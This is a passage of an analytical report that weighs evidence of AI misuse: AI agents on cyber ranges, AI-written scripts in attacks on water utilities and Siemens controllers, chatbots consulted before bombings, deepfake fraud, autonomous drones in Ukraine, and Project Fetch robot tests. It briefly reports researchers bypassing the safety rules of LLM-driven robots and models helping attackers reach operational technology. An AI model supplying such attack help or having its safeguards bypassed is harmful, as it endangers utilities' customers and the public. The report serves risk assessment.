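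Many organisations have weaker defences than Zero Energy. In November, the NCSC found that attackers using AI agents were exploiting familiar weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). A cyber range without defenders may be fairly realistic for a small utility with no night-time security staff.

### From access to damage

Reaching a controller is only part of an attack on a plant. Equipment differs even between plants that do the same job, which may have bought their controllers from different manufacturers, decades apart, and modified them since. An agent that finishes Cooling Tower has handled one simulated installation. Booz Allen's agents did handle unfamiliar systems, which suggests that differences in equipment are a weaker barrier than they used to be, but eight laboratory scenarios can't represent the variety of real plants.

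Many plants also have safety systems that work separately from the normal controls. For example, a relief valve opens when pressure gets too high, and a shutdown system can stop a process that leaves its safe limits. Some of these devices are purely mechanical, so software can't switch them off. Operators may also be able to run equipment by hand. A cyber range test that counts access to the controls as success doesn't measure whether these protections would have prevented harm.

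To turn access into serious damage, an intruder needs enough engineering knowledge to understand how the process behaves, what its safety margins are and how the staff will react. Interrupting a service usually takes less knowledge than destroying equipment, and injuring people on a large scale may take much more. Stuxnet's creators needed detailed knowledge of the particular Iranian machines they meant to damage. An LLM may well be able to supply the general engineering knowledge, but the details of one plant may be found only in its own records or known only to its operators, much like the local know-how that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found in weapons programmes.

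In the chain model, this engineering knowledge limits the chance of serious damage, as hands-on work does in biology. If only one in ten intruders who reached a plant's controls could cause serious damage, better hacking alone could not raise the chance of such damage above 10%. Murray and colleagues' simulated experts judged that sophisticated software exploits were the limit on AI's help with sabotage in 2025. After Zero Energy, that limit looks much weaker, and engineering knowledge is more likely to be the obstacle. Public tests have measured this knowledge far less than hacking.

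Sabin points out that even a failed attack could disrupt essential services. A failed attempt to make a biological weapon, by contrast, usually harms nobody except the person making it. Industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so a clumsy agent might accidentally stop a water plant while looking for something else. A cyber range that scores only completed steps would record that run as a failure.

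## Recorded misuse: fraud, advice to attackers and cyberattacks

Trials and cyber ranges show what people or agents can do with AI under set conditions, while incidents show what people have tried and what damage followed. But an incident is recorded as AI misuse only if somebody finds out that AI was involved. The evidence may be the AI's own output, such as a faked video or a script left on a victim's computer, or a chat log on a phone or an AI company's servers. In other cases, investigators infer the use of AI from an intruder's speed. There is good evidence of AI involvement in some non-physical harms, but it is missing for the attacks that have done the most damage to physical equipment.

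### Fraud, fake images and influence campaigns

In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated fakes of colleagues. AI clearly contributed to the loss, because the fake call persuaded the employee to pay.

Most frauds leave no such evidence. Someone who receives a fluent, well-targeted message can't tell whether a person or an LLM wrote it, and neither can the police officer who takes the report. Official totals are therefore of little use for measuring AI's role. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, but that figure covers all internet crime reported to it. To take two invented shares, AI-assisted crime would account for $830 million if AI had a part in 5% of those losses, and $3.3 billion if it had a part in 20%. Either number would overstate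 the losses that AI caused, since fraudsters stole billions before LLMs existed and would have taken some of this money without them.

Fake intimate images are easier to attribute, because the picture itself shows that someone used software to make it. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made sexualised images of real women and children on a large scale. The UK regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, the social network where the images appeared. Such images cause harm even when nobody believes they are real, so labelling them "AI-generated" would not prevent it. Counting the victims is much harder than identifying the technology, because people share many of these images privately and the person shown may never find out.

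The best records of influence campaigns come from AI companies. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI reported in 2024 that it had disrupted more than 20 cyber and covert influence operations since the start of that year. OpenAI could link these operations to AI with some confidence because the operators had accounts on its service. But account logs record what the operators asked for, not whether the results changed any reader's mind. The total also combines propaganda with hacking, so it isn't a count of either.

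### People who consulted chatbots before attacks

On 1 January 2025, a soldier shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded, slightly injuring seven people. Police found that he had consulted ChatGPT while planning the attack. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help with an explosive device. OpenAI said the model had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity. Neither statement shows whether he needed the chatbot.

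In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. According to a federal complaint against an alleged accomplice, the bomber had used an AI chat program to research explosives. The charge concerned material that the accomplice had allegedly supplied, so the bomber depended on another person for part of the physical work.

These cases belong to the informational channel. They show that attackers consult chatbots, but not whether the chatbots helped them more than a search engine would have.

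Ordinary use of AI makes it harder to tell whether a chatbot helped an attacker. Suppose that 40% of adults use chatbots regularly (an invented figure) and that people who plan attacks do so at the same rate. If all the planners who use chatbots discussed their plans with them, investigators would find relevant chats in 40 of 100 plots, even if no chat had helped anyone. If regular use later rose to 60% of adults, the count would rise to 60 with no change in the danger. A log in which someone is stuck, gets an answer and then succeeds would be much better evidence of help than a log that only mentions the subject.

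The record also leaves out people who asked a chatbot for help, were refused and gave up, because they usually cause no incident. Police files therefore can't show how often safeguards work, only that in some cases they did not prevent an attack.

Private companies hold some of the relevant records. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over content about violence. It had not told the police, because it had not judged the threat imminent. The ban shows that the attacker had used a chatbot in a worrying way, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot helped with the shooting.

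### AI-assisted attacks on computer networks

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, describes attackers who use AI to automate several stages of an intrusion, from studying a target to taking its data. The "super intelligence" in the title is the US government's new name for AI, introduced by an executive order (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026).

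According to the notice, such campaigns have hit organisations around the world since at least October, in several critical infrastructure sectors including government and law enforcement. It cites the tool ARTEX as an example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. Skinner reports that various attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against targets in sectors including finance, defence, energy and healthcare. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has responded to what it called "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

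The notice doesn't give the number of victims or total losses, or name any attackers. It is good evidence that the attacks are happening but poor evidence of their scale. The FBI identifies AI use partly from traces of a known tool and partly from behaviour, such as how fast an intruder makes decisions and adapts after a failure. Traces of ARTEX are fairly strong evidence that someone ran it. Speed is weaker evidence because ordinary scripts are also fast, though they are less likely to adapt sensibly after a failure.

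The FBI also says AI-enabled attacks link several small configuration mistakes to gain control of a system. Similarly, the NCSC reported in November that AI-driven attacks had risen markedly but that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. According to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, the NCSC had already judged in an earlier assessment that AI would probably increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing methods, and would not create new ones. It also expected most groups to adapt commercial and open-source models, because few could build their own.

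Anthropic analysed 832 accounts involved in misuse, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Of these, 560 (67.3%) used AI to write malicious software, and 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network they had already entered. Use for phishing had fallen by 8.6%, which the firm takes as a sign that attackers have moved on to more serious uses.

That reading is plausible, but the same figures could come from a change in what Anthropic detects. A request for malicious software is also easier to recognise than a request for a polite email, which may be phishing or ordinary office work. As Mishcon de Reya points out, Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and more sophisticated attackers may choose other providers or open-source models to avoid its monitoring. The 832 accounts are only those Anthropic caught. If the most skilled attackers are the least likely to be among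 them, the sample will make AI misuse look less skilled than it is.

Incident responders, who investigate break-ins from the victim's side, see an attack's effects but rarely the attacker's chats with AI. In its AI Security 2026 report, the security company Sophos (2026) found that AI had shortened attackers' work from weeks to days but had not yet produced new types of attack. Sophos sells protection against these attacks, so it has a reason to stress urgency but less reason to emphasise that the techniques are old.

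### Attacks that reached for industrial equipment

Four recent cases involved the equipment of utilities or other industrial sites. Official alerts and investigators' findings support different things in each.

| Case | Evidence of AI use | Effect on equipment | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, December 2025 to February 2026 | Investigators recovered AI-written scripts | None found; the attempt failed | Unknown |
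| Siemens controllers in the United States, advisory of August 2026 | Five US agencies stated it | None reported | Not named |
| US water systems, July 2026 | None in the official alert | Loss of pressure, flooding and boil-water notices | Suspected Iranian link |
| Small UK generator, July 2026 | None made public | Reported four-day shutdown | Suspected Iranian link |

In Monterrey, intruders broke into the water utility's office network and then tried to reach its operational technology. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that the industrial security company Dragos examined 350 items left from the attack, most of them AI-generated malicious scripts. The attackers used Claude and GPT models to help plan and carry out the campaign. This is the best evidence of AI use in the four cases, because Dragos could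 examine the AI's output directly.

VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems* reports that the attackers made two automated attempts to log in to the equipment, both of which failed, and then went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that they had reached the control systems. AI helped the attackers find a route towards the equipment, which might otherwise have required someone with industrial experience, but the harm was purely informational.

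NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) on 19 August. It warns that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers (a form of operational technology) at US sites. The most targeted sectors included manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals and food. The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce such tools.

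CyberScoop's *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn* describes a CISA advisory about attackers using AI-written scripts against operational technology. Michael Garcia, a former senior CISA official, thought it was the first CISA advisory to describe such attacks. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably doing reconnaissance to develop their abilities and prepare for later disruption. The attackers had read and written data on controllers, possibly as a test. The advisory lists what could go wrong but doesn't report that any of it happened, and it names no country or group.

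The agencies' statement also gives no details of how they knew that AI had written the scripts. They may have recovered the code or have intelligence they can't publish. The statement carries some weight because five agencies agreed on it, but outsiders can't check it as they could a published analysis of the scripts.

### The July attacks on US water systems

The clearest physical effects occurred a few weeks before that advisory. On a Monday morning in late July, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports that residents saved water and drew on a storage tank while workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours. In Clayton County, near Atlanta, a pump station failed in the middle of the night,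 and the county told residents to boil their water.

FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert of 30 July, confirms that such attacks reduced pressure and caused flooding at some sites. When pressure falls, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so utilities issue boil-water notices before anyone has found contamination. The attackers mostly locked operators out of their controllers, so staff could no longer monitor or direct the equipment. At least one organisation also found that someone had altered the files containing its controllers' instructions, which is more worrying than a lockout because staff may not notice it.

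The number of victims depends on whether a source counted systems that hackers probed, systems that lost their controller or systems that appeared in the news. The FBI had reports from at least seven states by 30 July. CISA counted more than 100 internet-connected water systems that hackers had targeted during July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, put the reach at 12 states and 100 municipalities or more in *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*. CSIS later made a map from public reports. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) lists the map's figures by state, which add up to only 55 attacks in nine states.

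Minnesota had 36 of those 55 attacks. A Small Wars Journal article suggests that the hackers may have chosen the state for its role in that year's elections. Another possible explanation is that one weakness exposed many neighbouring towns, since the FBI and EPA noted that several victims had similar network set-ups from outside suppliers. Minnesota may also have looked harder for victims than other states did, or been more open about them.

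Most of the damage was slight. CSIS rated the Georgia attack medium and all the others lower. But the boil-water notice in Georgia affected hundreds of thousands of customers, according to Straight Arrow's *12 states, 100 towns*. CSIS credits manual controls and backup supplies with preventing severe effects such as flooding or contamination, although the FBI and EPA had by then received some reports of flooding. Manual control is the kind of last barrier that cyber ranges leave out, and it worked because small plants still have people who can operate a pump by hand.

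### Who attacked the water systems, and whether AI helped

Suspicion fell on Iran, which was at war with the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) reported on 10 August that US intelligence agencies blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard for the campaign in Minnesota. Two days later, McLaughlin wrote that the government had not officially said who was responsible and that no known Iranian group had claimed the attacks. CSIS reports a claim, which may have come later, by CyberAv3ngers, a group that it and others link to the Revolutionary Guard. But CSIS also notes that Iranian groups exaggerate their attacks for effect, so the claim isn't proof. An Iranian link is likely, but the US government does not appear to have publicly confirmed it.

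The evidence that AI contributed is much weaker. The alert from the FBI and EPA doesn't mention AI. McLaughlin describes attackers targeting devices that were open to the internet and still had their factory passwords, and CSIS calls the methods basic. Such an attack requires little skill that AI could supply.

In late August, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) linked the water attacks to AI because the AI-written scripts targeted a device that had played a key role in them. The link is only to a type of device, since the FBI had observed the water attacks on Rockwell Automation controllers, whereas the August advisory was about Siemens. The same people could be behind both, as *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that US agencies had said in July that Iran-affiliated hackers were targeting several brands.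 But none of this shows that AI helped to stop the pump in Braham.

The group's history also makes some use of AI plausible, though this evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI said in 2024 that CyberAv3ngers had used ChatGPT, according to SecurityWeek. If that group carried out the July attacks, it had known how to use an LLM for at least two years, and it would be slightly surprising if it had stopped. This doesn't show that the attacks needed AI, and the group's earlier record suggests that they didn't. The Irish Times (2026) reports that a 2023 campaign, which the United States attributes to CyberAv3ngers, compromised at least 75 devices in several sectors. AI agents could do far less at that time. The group has also attacked a water utility in Ireland, where people went without water for two days.

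July was still unusual. Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, told McLaughlin that he couldn't recall another time when so many targets were hit at once with an effect on operations. The war could explain this without AI, because it gave Iran a reason to attack more often. In the formula for expected harm, a war and an AI that speeds up each attack both raise the number of attempts, so we can't tell from a jump in incidents which was responsible.

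### The reported shutdown of a UK power plant

The Telegraph reported on 22 August that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. In a statement carried by The Irish Times, the energy department acknowledged an incident at "a small-scale energy generator" and said that the wider energy system had never been at risk. A spokesperson called the generator "tiny" compared with what would count as a power plant, according to CPO Magazine's *Iranian-Linked Cyber Attack Shuts Down a UK Power Plant*. The government has not attributed the attack to any state or group.

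The claims about the length of the shutdown and the Iranian link come from the Telegraph's sources. Several other outlets carried the story, but SecurityWeek found that their accounts drew largely on the Telegraph's and that official bodies had provided almost no information, so the additional coverage gives little independent support for either claim.

Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* repeats the Telegraph's account that someone reported the incident to the NCSC, while The Irish Times understood that the NCSC had received no reports of outages from regulated operators of power stations. Both could be true if the generator was too small to be regulated.

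Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that he had medium confidence that the same attacker was behind the US and UK incidents. He also said that nobody outside the investigation knew what type of plant it was or which devices the hackers had reached. The methods are hard to compare without knowing the devices, so his judgement presumably rests mostly on timing and choice of target. No official statement mentions AI.

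### Old methods with less time and skill

Governments and security companies largely agree that AI has reduced the time and skill an attack takes without changing how attackers get in. Mueller told Sabin that attackers once might have had to obtain an industrial device or read its manuals before they could target it, and that AI shortens this work. Siemens stated that the August advisory described no new vulnerabilities in its controllers, according to Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*. Siemens has an interest in saying so, but the advisory also refers to known vulnerabilities and poorly protected devices.

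This is not very reassuring, because AI can increase the number of successful attacks even if the methods stay the same. Suppose a group has 100 working days and needs 10 days for each target, with a 4% chance of success each time (all invented figures). It attacks 10 targets and expects 0.4 successes. If AI cuts the work to two days per target, the group attacks 50 targets and expects two successes. AI also reduces the skill required, which brings in new attackers.

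If the experts are right that the methods are old, the old protections still work, and Garcia noticed that the August advisory recommended only well-known ones. A utility that takes its controllers off the internet and changes the factory passwords blocks the simplest attacks, whether or not AI wrote the attacker's script. Many utilities can't do much more than that quickly, because their equipment may be decades old and the manufacturer may have to approve each update or may no longer provide any.

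Weak targets may also explain why investigators keep finding old methods. An attacker has no reason to invent a technique for a device with a factory password. In AISI's Zero Energy range, where the easy routes were mostly closed, agents designed and built their own tools. The recorded incidents therefore show what attackers have needed to do so far, and AI may let them do much more against a better-defended plant. However, CISA found that the July attackers had targeted water organisations of every size, including some with mature security programmes, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026).

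People disagree more about how hard it is for an intruder with access to cause serious damage. Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that the reconnaissance described in the August advisory was the first half of an attack and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done." He argued to CyberScoop that someone who has mapped the data on a controller understands the process it runs and knows what an operator would fail to notice. If he is right, reconnaissance can give attackers the knowledge of a particular plant that they need for sabotage and would otherwise lack, and AI could help them gather it at many plants at once.

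The recorded attacks don't yet support this. The July attackers mostly locked operators out, which takes no understanding of the process. McLaughlin quotes Chris Hughes, a water operator in Vermont, who thought that poisoning a supply remotely might be difficult but had come to worry that a hacker could burst a pipe by varying the pressure. Proctor also has a commercial interest in the more alarming view. Still, attackers who intend to cause serious damage later would look much like the ones in the advisory, so the lack of damage so far doesn't show whether the attackers are unable to cause it or plan to do so later.

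### Why incident counts mislead

Nobody has a reliable count of AI-assisted cyberattacks or their share of all attacks. The head of the NCSC said that it had managed more than 200 incidents affecting the UK's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, with about 75% believed to be linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. That total doesn't separate out attacks that used AI, and in many cases the victims could not know whether AI was involved.

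Public incident databases depend on what journalists write. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor with an entry on the Monterrey attack, *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026). The monitor labelled the case as AI-related because a news article explicitly said that the hackers had used an AI system. AI also wrote the entry's summary. The label is right, since Dragos had recovered the scripts. But the same procedure could label the July water attacks as AI incidents because of a headline, and it would miss an AI-assisted attack if the reporter never learned about the AI.

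Many incidents never reach the press. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, many of them small and locally run. State officials told McLaughlin that they had trouble seeing what was happening inside these systems, and an operator whose pump fails may well assume a mechanical fault. Greig also reports that many owners of industrial controllers don't know their devices are open to the internet, because an outside supplier connected them. In Britain, the public didn't hear about the attack on the generator until about a month later.

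Missing cases lower the count and false labels raise it, so the total could be too high or too low. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. After the July attacks, alerts went out across the water sector and more operators presumably checked their equipment, which would raise the number of reported incidents even if attacks had levelled off.

Counts are also a poor guide to rare disasters. An attack with a 2% chance of happening each year has about a 92% chance of not happening in four years (0.98^4). Four years without a biological attack or the destruction of a large plant would therefore be little evidence of whether the annual risk was 2% or close to zero. Fraud happens every day, so a few years of records can show a trend if the attribution is sound.

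## Robots, drones and vehicles: tests and cases

Drone attacks also happen every day, and they are harder to overlook than fraud because they leave wreckage and injured people. But AI's role is often just as hard to establish, because a crater doesn't show whether a pilot or software guided the drone.

An attacker who wants AI to steer a machine can build or buy one for the purpose, hijack someone else's, or use a general model such as Claude to operate an ordinary robot. The evidence on these routes is very uneven. Armies have used AI-guided drones in combat, while the evidence on hijacked robots comes mainly from research demonstrations. A much-discussed test of an LLM with a robot used a robot dog and a beach ball.

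Most of the combat evidence comes from Ukraine, and not all of it is evidence of misuse. Few people would call it misuse when a country uses an AI-guided weapon against an invading army, although the term taken literally includes it. An attack on civilians is a much clearer case. The war also shows what cheap machines can now do, which is relevant to misuse elsewhere.

### Which parts of an attack AI performs

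People use "AI drone" for anything from a piloted aircraft with a tracking feature to one that picks its own target. It helps to divide an attack into separate jobs:

| Job | Who usually does it | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the place and kind of target | People | Recommend targets and plans |
| Flying there | Pilots, or a programmed route | Navigate without a radio link |
| Picking the exact object to hit | People | Pick it from types it has learned to recognise |
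| Making the final approach | Pilots or AI | Follow an object that a pilot has chosen |

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that, until this summer, the only widespread use of machine vision by both armies in the Ukraine war was to lock on to a target after an operator had chosen it. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, adds that both sides have used AI to navigate and to recognise targets, but that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield.

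Ukrainian and Russian troops launch thousands of drones a day at each other. Pilots still fly most of them, according to a Reuters story from June, AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026). CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes significant progress in partial autonomy, with people still critical to decisions about whether to attack. The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes machine guns that a person controls remotely while AI helps track the target, according to BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*.

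Armies want AI to guide drones on the final approach largely because jamming, a form of radio interference, can cut the link between pilot and drone. NDTV's *Ukraine Bets On Battlefield AI As The Race For Weapons Autonomy Intensifies* reports that many newer systems can stay fixed on a target despite jamming. The benefit of AI therefore depends on the target's defences. In most places outside a war, nobody is jamming, so a practised pilot might do about as well without AI, and it would mainly help people who can't fly well.

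Ground robots are much less common than drones. According to NDTV, Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that ground robots had supported more than 20,000 missions over three months of 2026. That is about 220 a day, including supply runs and medical evacuations as well as combat. Al Jazeera's *What Do Ukraine's Robot Soldiers Mean For The Future Of Warfare* reports that human operators have so far stayed in control of these robots, and that uneven terrain can still stop them.

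### The July attack in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a student and two men. The New York Times later reported, citing findings by Ukrainian experts, officials and forensic investigators, that no person had been steering the drone.

Meduza reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that the group of about six that included the deadly one sent no radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones, each costing a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said that the computer in the drone that struck the city held images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and that its code showed which kinds of target it was trained to recognise. They believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as the petrol station, and that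 the drone then picked the exact object to hit, possibly a propane tank.

The missing antenna is strong evidence that no pilot was in control at the end. It doesn't show that AI chose the target, because missiles have flown to fixed coordinates without a pilot for decades. The claim that AI chose the target depends on the camera and the code, and the people who examined the code work for one side in the war. Reporters photographed the Nvidia computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, but their article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. The evidence that Russia has such drones is therefore stronger than the evidence about what this one did in its last seconds.

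*‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, calls the attack the first recorded case of Russia using a fully autonomous attack drone. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes a possible earlier case, a Russian V2U drone that Ukrainian forces intercepted in October 2025 and that could reportedly identify and select targets by itself. The accounts are compatible if the July attack was the first known killing by such a drone. Ukraine is also testing AI that selects targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

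Older statements about autonomous weapons should be read with care for the same reason. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew on more than a dozen interviews to conclude that no weapon yet combined navigation, detection, selection and attack without a pilot. The Zaporizhzhia drone seems to have done all of these except choose the general area. Perlo and colleagues' more modest 2025 claim, that fully autonomous military robots were "not yet widely used in combat", still appears to be true.

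### Software that advises commanders

AI also has uses in the war besides steering. Marina Miron, a defence researcher at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that a drone can spot something and report it to software that places it on a live map and notifies the nearest artillery unit. Ukraine is developing such a system, called DELTA, and Russia has been giving its own version, Svod, to front-line units.

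Software that tells people where to fire belongs to the informational channel, because people do the firing. AI that plans attacks belongs there too. A senior Ukrainian air defence commander told Reuters of concern about Russia's increasing use of AI to plan drone and missile attacks on cities, which could greatly shorten the preparation for each attack. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) also reports that Anthropic has found Russian operators handing espionage and weapons work to AI agents. An agent that helps engineers develop a drone supplies information, even if the drone later kills someone.

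Counting all military AI as physical would therefore exaggerate the physical channel. The line between advising commanders and controlling weapons becomes less clear, however, if an officer approves every recommendation within seconds. Both armies claim that a person makes the final decision, but Miron said it was impossible to find out how far that was true, and that commanders under pressure often do as the AI suggests.

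### What the casualty figures can show

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) records at least 372 civilians killed and 1,981 injured in October 2026, 95% more casualties than a year earlier. Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026) reports that more civilians died in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025. These totals cover every kind of weapon.

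UN monitors verified 2,433 civilian casualties in Ukraine in September, according to EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026). Short-range drones caused 562 of them (23%), and long-range missiles and drones caused another 1,284 (53%). Because the second figure doesn't separate missiles from drones, drones of all kinds caused between 23% and 76% of the casualties. The upper figure assumes that every long-range weapon was a drone.

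AI's share of victims must be lower than that of drones, since pilots guide most short-range drones and many long-range ones can follow a programmed route. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many victims would have escaped harm if the drones had no AI. The three people killed in Zaporizhzhia are the best-documented victims of a drone that picked its own target, and Russia could probably have hit a petrol station by other means.

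Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95% (Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). He was calling for an "Army of Robots" at the time, so he had a reason to stress drones' importance. Even if the number is right, it measures how much armies rely on drones and should not be quoted as the share of strikes that AI carries out.

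### Armed groups and criminals

Brundage and colleagues noted in 2018 that the Islamic State had attacked with drones, but that people piloted them. More recent evidence on crime in Europe comes from a study of drones and robots that the Innovation Lab of Europol, the European Union's police agency, published on 8 December 2025 (Riehle (2026), in *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*).

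According to the Irish Examiner's *We must match drone and robot tech*, Europol found that criminals and terrorists were already using drone technology developed in recent wars. Europol also found drone pilots selling their services online and an increase in reported drone use around European infrastructure, especially airports.

None of this requires AI. A drone near an airport may have a pilot a few streets away, and reports of drones can rise because people are looking for them. The trade in pilots is more informative because it suggests that some criminals find flying hard enough to pay someone else to do it. Software that flies the drone could replace the hired pilot, much as an LLM might replace a specialist in planning biological work. Using such software would also remove a person who might refuse the job or go to the police.

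Futurism's *Crimes of the Future* describes a Europol scenario for 2035 in which criminals hijack autonomous vehicles, drones and humanoid robots. Van der Hoeven explains in *Europol Warns* that the study sketches plausible scenarios and doesn't predict an imminent dystopia. The study is useful to police deciding what to prepare for, but it shouldn't count as evidence that such crimes are common or even likely.

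Hardware controls may not prevent military methods from spreading. The Russian drones used an Nvidia computer that the company doesn't sell in Russia, but Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that it was available through resale markets. But a state at war also supplied the airframe, the explosives, the trained recognition software and people to launch the drones in waves. A small group would have to find or do without most of this, and the low price of one component is a poor guide to how hard the rest would be.

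### Civilian machines under someone else's control

Research cited by Perlo and colleagues has shown that people can bypass the safety rules of some commercial four-legged robots and driving assistants, with potentially dangerous physical results. The LLM-based models these machines run on have the same weakness.

These demonstrations by researchers show that such attacks are possible, but give little idea of how often criminals will carry them out. Perlo and colleagues regarded commercial machines as a more immediate risk than autonomous military robots, partly because military robots of this kind were still rare in combat. Since then, the clearest cases of death have involved a purpose-built military drone. Their survey deals mainly with civilian uses, which may explain its emphasis on commercial machines, but the later deaths are a reason not to treat hijacking as the leading physical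 threat just because the demonstrations are vivid.

Hijacking could still matter a great deal because it spares an attacker most of the expense and effort. The owner has already bought the machine, and a delivery robot or a car is already near people. If thousands of machines run the same software, one flaw might affect all of them, and an attack could spread as a computer attack does. But the network connection that exposes the machines to attack also lets their manufacturer repair or stop them. The damage would depend heavily on whether the manufacturer noticed the attack within minutes or days.

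Fleets also differ in the harm they could do. A car is heavy and fast enough to kill someone in an ordinary collision, while a small household robot is much less dangerous but may be more useful for spying. The number of connected robots in use would therefore be a poor measure of this risk without data on their weight, speed and location.

### Project Fetch and its follow-up

An LLM might help people program ordinary robots when they don't know how. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested this with eight of the company's researchers and engineers, who had little experience with robots. Anthropic randomly divided them into two teams of four and gave each team a robot dog. One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet. The robot, a Go2, costs $16,900 according to dev.ua's *Anthropic's Claude can now control a robot dog*.

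The teams had one day to get the robot dog to fetch a beach ball, in three phases. They first practiced with the manufacturer's handheld controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the dog, read its camera and laser sensor, and write a program to drive it. Finally, they had to make the dog find and fetch the ball without a person steering it.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. The teams differed more in speed. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both completed. Neither team got the robot dog to fetch the ball by itself, though the team with Claude came close.

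Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest connection method after believing incorrect information online, and had still not connected by lunch. The organisers eventually gave it a hint, which presumably made the final gap between the teams smaller. Once connected, it wrote its driving program faster than the team with Claude did, although the program was harder to use. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

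The experiment compared only two teams, too few to support Anthropic's conclusion that it demonstrated "substantial AI uplift in robotics". Even if Claude had made no difference, the team that had it would have been faster half the time because of luck in who was on it. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so the team without it had lost a familiar tool. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and expects a smaller gap among people less used to AI. The observations about where each team got stuck are more reliable than the ratio of their times.

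The follow-up, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), removed the team and gave the newer Claude Opus 4.7 the tasks that didn't need a handheld controller. A researcher connected a laptop to the dog, entered a first prompt and approved the model's commands, but gave no other help. Claude Opus 4.1, the model used in the original experiment, could not do the tasks alone.

| | Four tasks that both teams had completed | Lines of code written |
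|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude, 2025 | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude, 2025 | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude and 38 times as fast as the team without it. Ilie and colleagues ran the model three times, and its times varied little. The gap between the model and the teams is stronger evidence than the gap between the two teams, because luck in choosing four people could hardly produce a difference that large. The people weren't robotics experts, so the result doesn't show how the model compares with experts.

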